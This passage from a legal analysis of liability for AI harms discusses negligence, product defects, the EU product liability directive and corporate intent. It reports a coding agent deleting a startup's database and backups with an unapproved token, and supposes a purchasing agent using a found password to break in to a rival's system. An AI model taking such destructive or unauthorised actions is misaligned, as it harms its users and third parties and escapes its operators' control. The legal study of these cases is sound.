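That leaves negligence as the main route for most victims. The victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The defendant can argue that the victim was careless too, which usually reduces the damages, or that the victim knowingly accepted the risk.

An AI company's liability depends largely on what it could have foreseen. The taskforce's draft statement, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* describes it, defined AI partly by the unpredictable relationship between its inputs and outputs. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Developers may still be liable for harm that comes about in a surprising way, because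 a defendant usually has to foresee only the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked a lamp into the hole and suffered burns in an explosion. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, and that was enough. By the same reasoning, a developer that could foresee unwanted deletions could be liable even if it could not foresee which volume the agent would delete.

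The taskforce also expects developers to bear more liability as users do less of the work. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode.

The evidence of carelessness in the PocketOS case is fairly good. Leib reports Crane's point that Cursor's best-practices blog recommends human approval for privileged operations, so the company had already described the precaution that its product did not enforce. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers, which makes it hard to argue that Railway could not have foreseen an agent using its interface. Railway's best reply is that other cloud providers also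 treat a valid token as permission. Common practice is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the court inferred that someone inside had been careless. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court could similarly infer fault when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, without examining the vehicle's data. The inference is harder to draw in the PocketOS case. It traditionally requires that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident, and four companies each controlled a part of it.

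The kind of loss is a more serious problem. Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage. Without a contract or special relationship, victims usually cannot recover purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The rental firms had no obvious relationship with Anysphere or Anthropic. They could sue PocketOS under their contracts, and PocketOS could make claims against its own suppliers, but supplier contracts often cap liability. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* observes that contracts will often settle who bears the risk, and that difficulties arise where there is no contract.

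*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes two changes that would help such victims. Courts would let people recover economic or emotional losses when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Under a "malfunction doctrine", courts would also let a case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour was closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety.

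Intent complicates the comparison with deliberate wrongs, because it is part of what makes many of them wrongs. Someone who uses a stranger's key to destroy records has done something very different from an engineer who wipes the wrong disk with the company's own key, though the commands may be identical. The PocketOS agent used its customer's own token for a purpose nobody had approved, so its case falls between these two. The alternative test, based on legitimate expectations of safety, seems easier to apply to it.

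Other scholars doubt that the law needs even this much adjustment. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general rules about harm, contract and fraud can govern AI as they governed earlier technologies, and that lawmakers who rush to write special rules tend to entrench the largest companies. The PocketOS facts support him on carelessness, because a court could assess it with rules from the 1930s. They support him less on compensation, because the victims with the least control over the agent would also have the weakest claims.

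### Risky agents without intentions

Many rules outside negligence depend on a state of mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if a wrong requires intent and software has none, a company could avoid liability by having software do what an employee used to do. They argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

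One proposed remedy is to ascribe intent to an AI program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Another is to hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard. Where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, these people would have to act reasonably. Where the law is already stricter, as it is for trustees and advisers who owe their clients the highest care, it would stay as strict.

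In American defamation law, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes, Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in the chatbot. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model, filtering its output and warning users. A person who publishes the list would still face the ordinary rules, and anyone who asks a chatbot for damaging information about someone should expect it to make things up.

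In copyright law, "wilful" infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work. One proposal would treat a company's use of protected works as fair if the company had taken reasonable steps, such as using filters, to keep its model from copying them.

Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for asking about a human speaker's state of mind is to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who had sent threatening messages had some awareness that they could be taken as threats. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people unsure where the legal line fell might censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective standard.

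However, a program's developer can censor it. A company facing liability for every careless falsehood about a senator may train its chatbot to say nothing critical about senators, true or false. Users would then lose accurate criticism, although the chatbot itself would lose nothing. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not protect a malicious speaker just because an audience would like to listen. This shows that listeners' interests do not add to a speaker's protection, but not that those interests are irrelevant when there is no human speaker. A reasonable-care rule ought to treat excessive silence as a harm.

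Besides protecting liberty, criminal courts require intent partly because it is unfair to condemn someone as a deliberate wrongdoer for a mistake. That unfairness still matters under the proposal, because human beings answer for the program. An order to pay damages under an objective standard is easy to defend, but a prison sentence for an engineer who was merely careless in building something would need further argument.

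The presumption of intent also goes further than the precedent Ayres and Balkin cite for it. The passage from the *Restatement (Second)* treats an actor who *knows* that a result is practically certain as having wanted it. Presuming intent from foreseeability alone removes the requirement that the actor know. In a shorter version for an Oxford law blog, Ayres and Balkin tie the presumption to what actors know, which is closer to the precedent but harder to apply to a language model. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jury might have thought it had to presume that people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. This constitutional protection would apply to an engineer on trial for what software did, though not to the software itself.

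The presumption would probably misdescribe the PocketOS deletion. Losing the records was a foreseeable result of wiping a volume, so the agent would count as having intended it, even though the available evidence suggests it guessed badly. The objective standard avoids this problem because a court would ask whether Anysphere should have required confirmation and whether Railway should have delayed the deletion. The answers would be the same whether the agent had no intent, a harmless one or a hidden one.

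### Three kinds of product defect

Ayres and Balkin compare a defamatory chatbot to a defectively designed product, and many American plaintiffs now turn to product liability. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes it as holding commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of defective products. The victim must prove that the product was defective when it left the seller and that the defect caused the harm. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* calls the field a mixture of tort and contract law. Plaintiffs often bring negligence claims alongside strict liability claims.

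US law recognises three kinds of defect:

| Defect | Test | Possible example in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | An update leaves the safety filter off one group of servers |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The agent can delete storage without asking anyone |
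| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The manual omits that the agent may use keys it finds in unrelated files |

The design test in the table comes from the *Restatement (Third)* and is a version of the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of improving it. Under the older consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. States differ on which test they use. In California a plaintiff can use either, and once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed the consumer-expectation test in 2015 and declined to require proof of an alternative design.

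Consumer expectations are an unreliable standard for AI. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, so a company could argue that nobody expects its product to be reliable, and each well-publicised failure would strengthen that argument. Crane expected more, telling ABC News, "I thought we were protected" (quoted by Leib). A court would have to decide whether the ordinary user is more like Crane or the critics who told him he should have known better.

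Sellers can argue in their defence that the victim misused the product in a way nobody could foresee, that someone altered it after the sale, or that the victim was careless. A warning does not excuse a bad design if a reasonable change would have removed the danger. The supplier of a component is usually liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product. Anthropic could use this rule, since it supplied the model and Anysphere built the agent around it.

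### Defects when the output varies

A car with a cracked axle differs from the others on the production line, but a language model that deletes a database is normally running the same parameters as every other copy, and may do something harmless the next time it faces the same situation. A plaintiff could still call the deletion a manufacturing defect, arguing that the developer intended an agent that never destroys data without permission. Accepting that argument would make the developer strictly liable whenever the agent departed from what the developer intended. A court might well reject it, because the agent worked as built, and the developer accepted some rate of bad outputs by building it that way.

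If so, the plaintiff has to challenge the design. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes a debate over whether to define defects in AI by average performance, inherent risk or user control. The choice can decide a case. Suppose an agent meets a credential problem in one of every 200 tasks and wrongly deletes something in one of every 50 such problems, which is once in 10,000 tasks overall. If human engineers make the same mistake once in 5,000 tasks, the agent is safer on average.

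Over 50,000 tasks, however, the agent will run into about 250 credential problems and cause about five deletions. Suppose each deletion costs a customer $20,000, and each interruption costs $10 if the agent has to ask before using a key nobody gave it. The change costs 250 × $10 = $2,500 and saves up to 5 × $20,000 = $100,000, so the design is defective under the risk-utility test despite its good average. The test compares the agent with a better-designed agent, so the comparison with human engineers shows at most that it was sensible to sell some kind of agent.

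Reruns can supply these figures, so opacity matters less here than it does for proving causation. UIC Law Library points out that the plaintiff has to link a specific decision by the AI to the harm, and that a system which keeps learning may no longer be the one the developer released. Where the evidence has disappeared, some US courts infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only because of one and the plaintiff can rule out other causes. This would help the owner of a new car whose brakes fail on the first day more than it would help PocketOS, whose own token and missing backups are obvious other possible causes.

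### Software as a product

All of this applies only to products. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, products are mainly tangible goods, and services are not products. American courts have also generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, so a book's publisher is not strictly liable for harm that results when a reader acts on it. Software fits neither category well.

The leading AI decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the developer of the Character.AI app, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbots on the app. The case was at an early stage, so the court had to assume that her allegations were true and decide only whether her claims could proceed.

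The defendants argued that the app was a service. The court looked at earlier cases on apps, including a Florida case in which a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial judge in that case had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not the ideas in it. Garcia objected to what the chatbots had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product for the claims that arose from such design defects, but not for those that arose from ideas or expressions in the app.

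The distinction between a product's design and the ideas in its output may be hard to maintain. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and a good lawyer can argue the same about almost anything a chatbot writes. The distinction is easier to draw for a coding agent. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume was text, but no one would defend it as an expression of ideas, and a missing confirmation step is plainly part of the design.

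The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida also let Garcia's negligence claim proceed, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. The court was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech under the First Amendment. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, because Garcia had not adequately alleged outrageous conduct. It also quotes the court's view that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. A model supplier can therefore lose the protection of the component rule if it works closely with the final product's maker.

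Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are applying to AI an approach they first developed for social media. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* is more sceptical and warns that early victories like this may give plaintiffs false hope. The caution is reasonable because one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss does not bind other courts or decide whether the app was defective.

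### The European Union's product liability directive

European lawmakers have settled by statute what the Florida court had to argue by analogy. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and includes software in its definition of a product. After a correction in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses for businesses that resell agents. The Directive excludes free and open-source software that is supplied non-commercially.

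Suppose a French family buys an AI assistant in 2027 and asks it to tidy a laptop, and the assistant deletes fifteen years of photographs. The family has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If the manufacturer should have expected the assistant to use a cloud service that deletes files instantly, it would therefore have to account for that risk.

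The family will know very little about what happened inside the assistant. If it presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following applies:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence
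- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation as well. It must also presume a defect, causation or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The assistant deleted photographs that nobody asked it to delete, which looks like an obvious malfunction, so the family would have a good chance of winning even if they never learned why it did so.

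The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a manufacturer that never logged what its assistant did has nothing to hand over. The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult may still help the family, but companies would have a clearer incentive to keep records if the Directive counted missing logs against those that chose not to keep them.

The manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence does not cover defects due to software, updates or missing safety updates that remain within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The family's failure to keep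 a copy of the photographs might reduce its damages, but a third party's contribution to the loss would not. The manufacturer could not exclude its liability in the terms of service.

PocketOS would get nothing from these rules even if the agent had gone on sale in Europe a year later, because they allow only natural persons to claim and exclude data used for professional purposes. A customer who arrived at a rental counter and found no car could not claim for lost money or time alone. Businesses and people with purely financial losses must rely on contracts and national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made ordinary fault-based claims easier to prove. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) covers renewed calls for rules to fill the gap.

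### Where fault comes back

Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, which require no proof of fault. But a design claim under the risk-utility test usually depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is very close to asking whether the designers were careful. Ayres and Balkin would make designers liable for negligence in designing and training a model, and then say, almost without comment on the shift, that the right comparison is a defective product. Because harm from a language model will usually result from its design, most "strict" liability claims about AI are likely to become disputes over what a reasonable developer would have built.

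Warning claims also depend on reasonableness. In Europe, the defence for undiscoverable defects reintroduces part of the same inquiry under a stricter standard. The defence applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, so a company cannot rely on having failed to look. A developer whose tests had already revealed the unwanted deletions could not use it.

The fault in question belongs to people and companies, and evidence of it exists in emails, test results and design documents. But the developer holds most of that evidence, and creates more of it by testing thoroughly. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability may discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems.

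In US federal court, a plaintiff cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product defective. PocketOS therefore could not use Railway's new 48-hour delay to prove that the old interface was badly designed. It could, however, point to the delay that Railway's dashboard already had before the deletion, which shows that a safer design was available. No comparable general rule excludes a test report that predicted the accident.

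## How courts attribute a state of mind to a corporation

Many offences require purpose or knowledge, so courts cannot always judge conduct alone. The law's main experience with actors that have no single mind comes from corporations. Courts have convicted corporations of deliberate crimes for more than a century and have developed several ways to decide what a company knew or intended.

Suppose a freight company builds a purchasing agent on a licensed language model and tells it to find cheaper fuel and storage. The agent finds a rival's password in a forwarded email, logs in to the rival's system and copies the prices the rival pays its suppliers. A clerk who did this deliberately in the United States would probably commit a federal crime, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Nobody at the company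 told the agent to log in, and at first nobody knows that it did.

### Imputing an employee's intent

In US federal courts, a company is guilty of an employee's crime if the employee committed it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Courts took this rule, called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), from the civil law that makes employers liable for their employees' acts. The leading case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which a railroad's traffic manager and his assistant gave sugar refiners illegal rebates on the published freight rate. The Supreme Court upheld the railroad's conviction and a fine of $108,000, reasoning that a company acts through its agents and that their purposes can count as its own.

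Gervais and Nay cite corporate crime to show how far criminal law already departs from individual minds. *New York Central* gives them limited support, because the traffic managers knew what they were doing and the Court attributed their intent to the railroad. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe in *Operational Agency* that such rules presuppose a culpable human. The freight company has no such person, so a court has no intent to impute to it.

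Imputation works when people use software to carry out a crime they have planned. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes two sellers of posters on Amazon's marketplace who agreed to match prices. One programmed its software to price just below the cheapest competitor outside the agreement, and the other set its software to copy that price. The software ran the scheme largely by itself, but the US Justice Department could still charge executives because people had designed the software to collude.

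Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, expects more cases in which no employee had the required state of mind. The programmers often work for a different company from the one using the software, and machine learning can produce harmful behaviour even if everyone involved is innocent. Some employees may have been careless, but Diamantis points out in a 2019 post for Oxford Law Blogs that many of the most significant corporate liability statutes require purpose or knowledge. A freight company engineer who had seen the agent try stray passwords in testing might be reckless, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access.

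A federal appeals court considered the same Act in August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users, although Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out. According to Shumaker's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* (2026), the court called the agent "a tool, not a person" and found, on the evidence so far, that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The freight company would have more trouble arguing this, since it both operates the agent and gives it tasks. But if the agent is only a tool, prosecutors still need a human being who meant to get into the rival's system.

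### The directing mind

English courts traditionally asked whether the guilty person was senior enough to count as the company itself. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on its shelves, and the shop manager failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken reasonable precautions. The House of Lords accepted the defence, holding that the directors and other top managers were the company's "directing mind and will" and that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person".

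This makes the largest companies the hardest to convict. *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (Bant and Faugno, 2024) points out that knowledge in a big company is usually scattered among departments, and that directors protect the company when they don't know about misconduct. The freight company's board asked for lower costs and never heard about the password, so the company would have no guilty intent under *Tesco*.

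The UK Parliament has since loosened the rule. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of fraud, bribery and other listed economic crimes if a senior manager commits them within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, so the freight company's head of purchasing might well qualify. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed extending this rule to all offences. Courts can now hold a company guilty through a wider range of managers, but they still have to find one who committed the crime, and the head of purchasing did not.

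The 2023 Act also made it an offence for large organisations to fail to prevent fraud. Prosecutors must show that someone associated with the organisation committed fraud, but not that management knew about it. This offence has the same gap when a company's software deceives customers and no human meant it to.

### Pooled knowledge

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals above that amount but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide up their work, and a company could otherwise avoid liability by ensuring that no single employee knew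 enough.

At the freight company, an engineer may know that the agent tries any password it finds, a sales assistant may know that the forwarded emails contain a rival's password, and a lawyer may know that the rival has not authorised anyone to use it. Pooling these innocent employees' knowledge shows that an intrusion was likely, but it does not establish a purpose, because it does not show that anyone wanted the intrusion. In the bank's case, too, the prosecution had to prove wilfulness separately from knowledge, and the court relied partly on evidence of flagrant indifference to the reporting rules.

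The usual objection to pooling employees' knowledge is that it attributes to the company a state of mind nobody had. If no employee was in a position to see that anything was wrong, a finding that the company "knew" misdescribes what happened. English courts have been receptive to this objection. When relatives of people who died on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sought a manslaughter case against the ferry company, the court refused to add up several employees' faults to find the company guilty. Bant and Faugno also reject simple pooling, because a corporation is not just the sum of its employees.

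Pooling employees' knowledge is easier to defend if "the bank knew" means that the bank held the information and had a duty to put it together. A large bank can build a system that adds up a customer's withdrawals, and a court can blame it for not doing so without assuming that the bank has a mind beyond those of its employees. Pooling therefore suits offences of failing to report or act on information much better than it suits crimes such as deliberate intrusion. AI may also make the excuse of scattered knowledge less believable, since a company whose AI agents can read every email and test report can easily bring the facts together.

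### Corporate culture

Australia's Criminal Code lets a court attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company as a whole. Prosecutors can prove that the company authorised or permitted an offence by showing that its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or the relevant part of it.

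If the freight company's engineers routinely let software agents work around access controls, and managers praised the savings without asking how the agents achieved them, that would be good evidence of a culture that tolerated intrusion. But the Code generally attributes a criminal act to a company only if an employee, officer or legal agent committed it. Software is none of these, so the prosecution might prove that the culture existed and still fail to prove that the company committed the act.

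These provisions date from the 1990s, and Bant and Faugno report that no case has yet been decided on them. The only prosecution to reach trial ended before the jury could consider it, partly because the provisions did not cover dishonesty, which the offence required. The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended dropping the failure-to-create limb because it would require prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular culture did not exist. Courts do consider whether a company's culture is conducive to compliance when they set civil penalties.

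### Purpose in the systems a company runs

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has developed a theory called "systems intentionality". In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that companies reveal their intentions and knowledge through the systems they actually run, including informal practices, default settings and automated tools. Her main example is a cook with a cake recipe. The cook clearly means to bake a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing, or a helper does it hoping the cake will fail. If the cook keeps producing pancakes, says each time that it was a mistake and never changes the recipe, the natural conclusion is that the cook wants pancakes.

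On this view, a company generally intends the conduct its system is set up to produce, though whether it intends a particular result is a separate question. The company can argue that the result was a mistake, for example because a machine broke down or an employee sabotaged the process, but Bant says the company must prove this.

The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) gave the theory its most important judicial support. A private college whose courses were funded by government loans removed enrolment safeguards that had protected people who were unsuitable for the courses or did not realise they had enrolled. The college claimed and kept about A$54 million in revenue for such students, according to the Australian law firm JWS (2024). The Court held that the college had acted unconscionably, in breach of consumer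 law. According to Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, the finding did not depend on evidence that the decision-makers wanted students to suffer.

Justice Gordon cited Bant's work and wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman developed a related approach, and Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, reads Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting systems reasoning. Bant calls their endorsement arguable. At most, four of the seven judges backed this reasoning, in a civil case about unconscionable conduct. The Court also found that Blake Wills, the college's acting chief executive for part of the period, was knowingly involved, so the case did not test whether a company can have a guilty state of mind when no human does.

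The freight company would provide such a test if its agent went on to log in to the rival's system 40 times over three months. Suppose the logs record every visit, the sales team uses the copied prices in its bids, and an engineer removes an approval step because it slows the agent down. Each employee knows only part of this and nobody intends an intrusion, so there is still no employee's intent to impute to the company. Under a systems approach, a court would treat the removal of the approval step much as the High Court treated the college's missing safeguards, and would take the pattern as evidence that the company meant to use its rival's data.

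The approach works less well for the agent's first login. Bant reasons that a company must know the critical features of its system, because otherwise the system would succeed only by luck. But unlike a recipe, an AI agent works out many of its own steps, and the freight company could benefit from lower prices for weeks without knowing how the agent had obtained them. The company's failure to respond after someone reads the logs or the rival complains is much better evidence of its state of mind. The PocketOS deletion happened once and harmed the agent's own user, so it would probably count as a mistake.

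The judges also differed over what makes a system the company's own. Edelman's version expressly includes automated processes, but he described systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant thinks this could let a company disown a longstanding practice by saying its executives never noticed it. Gordon accepted that a system may develop organically. Her version suits AI agents better because engineers often discover an agent's patterns of behaviour after deployment.

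Requiring the company to prove a mistake seems reasonable in a civil case, since the company holds the logs. In a criminal trial, it conflicts with the principle that the prosecution must prove guilt. A fairer rule would require the company to produce some evidence of a mistake and the prosecution to disprove it.

### The programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked for a human mind behind the software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017, a fault cut Quoine's trading program off from outside prices, and most offers disappeared from the exchange. B2C2's program then used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. Quoine's system accepted this price, about 250 times the market rate, on behalf of customers whose loans it was automatically closing out. Quoine cancelled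 the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the Court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Because the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the majority looked at what its programmer knew or believed when he wrote it, and at anything he learned between then and the trades. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when market data was inadequate, and had not foreseen such a mistake or tried to exploit one. Quoine lost, though one judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

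In *Quoine*, it made sense to consider the programmer's knowledge because he had chosen the price that the program later used. No one at the freight company chose the rival's system or the password, and a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. A court applying *Quoine* to the agent would find no guilty knowledge, and the less the engineers had learned about the agent's behaviour, the safer the company would be. Mance's test is more useful because it considers what a reasonable person would have realised from the results. Under that test, as under the systems approach, it would matter how the company reacted to the first suspicious prices.

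### Algorithms and the corporate mind

Diamantis separates the question of whether a company acted from the question of what it had in mind. On his "beneficial-control" account, an algorithm's conduct is the company's own if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include the power to monitor, modify and shut down the algorithm. He discusses Wanda Holbrook, whom a robot killed at a Michigan car parts plant in 2015. If the plant's owner could have modified, stopped or overridden the robot, the robot's act could count as the owner's. The freight company built its agent, can switch it off and benefits from the lower prices, so the login would be the company's act. His account would fill the gap in the Australian culture provisions.

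Diamantis's article *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) proposes that a company using algorithms in employees' roles be treated as having the same state of mind as a company whose employees behaved in the same way. If clerks had logged in to the rival's system 40 times and passed the prices to sales, a court would readily find intent, so under his proposal it would find intent here too. Like Ayres and Balkin, Diamantis wants to remove the legal advantage of replacing employees with software, which he thinks encourages companies to automate before the software is ready.

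Critics already consider respondeat superior too broad, because it can convict a company with a good compliance programme for the crime of one rogue employee. Diamantis replies that his control test determines only who acted, and that prosecutors would still have to prove a culpable state of mind. Another objection is that "substantial" is vague and that several companies may share control and benefit. He admits that these problems would make litigation expensive and unpredictable. He still prefers his test to strict liability, which he fears would discourage innovation, and to the present rule, which leaves many victims without a remedy.

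The parity rule removes the incentive to automate a crime, but it lets courts assume part of what a prosecutor would normally have to prove. Jurors' experience of other people doesn't help them judge software, so the law would be ascribing an intent that nobody may have had. This seems acceptable for civil penalties, but a criminal conviction also condemns the company as a deliberate wrongdoer. Convicting it of recklessness, or of failing to stop conduct it should have noticed, would be more accurate.

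### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework called Operational Agency, which treats an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people who built and used it. A diagram, the Operational Agency Graph, maps how developers, deployers, users and AI systems contributed to the harm so that a court can divide responsibility among them. The framework has three parts:

- **Goal-directedness** stands in for intent. A reward function designed to get around copyright protections would suggest that the developer intended infringement, while an instruction to maximise user engagement "at all costs" might suggest recklessness or negligence.
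- **Predictive processing** stands in for foresight. If a system's logs flagged a risk, its developer could not easily call the harm unforeseeable.
- **Safety architecture** stands in for care. A court would ask whether a safeguard would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

In the freight case, the goal of cheaper fuel and storage is innocent and would not show an intention to break in. A log entry identifying the password as another company's would be strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable, and a missing approval step would be evidence of carelessness. The framework therefore helps more with negligence and recklessness than with purpose, which is the hardest element to prove.

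Mukherjee and Chang call an AI system's goals the encoded will of its human creators. But training can produce a system with a different aim from the one its designers rewarded. Ward and colleagues' game-playing agent, for example, ignored the coin it was rewarded for collecting. A reward function is good evidence of what developers wanted but unreliable evidence of what the system pursues. If the two differ, the system's behaviour is weak evidence of its developers' intent.

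Mukherjee and Chang suggest that developers might be responsible for knowing about risks described in a model's training data. Read broadly, this would mean that the developer of a model trained on much of the internet had foreseen almost every crime, because the training data describes them. Mukherjee and Chang leave the limits to the courts. A warning that the system produced about a particular action is much stronger evidence of foresight, provided that someone had a reasonable chance to act on it.

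### Purpose or correlation

Anyone who infers purpose from a pattern in any of these ways risks mistaking correlation for intent. Diamantis gives the example of a lender whose automated system approves mortgages in a racially unequal way but may have a business justification. The system might be using race, or it might be using income or postcode, which are correlated with race, and the unequal results would look the same. Pricing software raises a similar problem. Mukherjee and Chang cite experiments in which AI pricing programs learned to charge unusually high prices without communicating or being programmed to collude. A prosecutor who inferred a conspiracy from matching prices alone would be wrong about those programs.

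Defenders of a systems approach can answer that, besides looking at the pattern, investigators can rerun the lending system with one fact changed, read the design documents and check what the company did once it learned of the disparity. If the lender studied the disparity, found a fairer model that was just as accurate and kept the old one, investigators can more easily infer its purpose. But evidence about one company's system cannot prove an agreement between two companies, so price-fixing laws that require an agreement may still not cover software that learns on its own to keep prices high.

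### Who bears the punishment

The railroad in *New York Central* argued that punishing a corporation punishes its innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because corporations already conducted most interstate business, and immunity would have made the law against rebates hard to enforce. Diamantis adds that, in fairness, those who benefit from an algorithm should also bear the cost of the harm it does. The objection still has some force, since the shareholders who profited may have sold their shares before a court imposes the fine, and employees may lose their jobs. But it applies more to fines than to convictions, and courts can impose other penalties.

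After a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, a jury convicted the utility PG&E in 2016 of violating safety rules and obstructing the investigation. The judge imposed the maximum fine of $3 million, which was trivial for a company of its size, and ordered probation, community service and an independent monitor. While PG&E was still on probation and under the monitor's supervision, its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, and the company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

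A judge sentencing the freight company could order it to preserve the agent's logs, restore the approval step and pay for outside audits. Shareholders would bear the cost, but the money would go toward detecting future intrusions.
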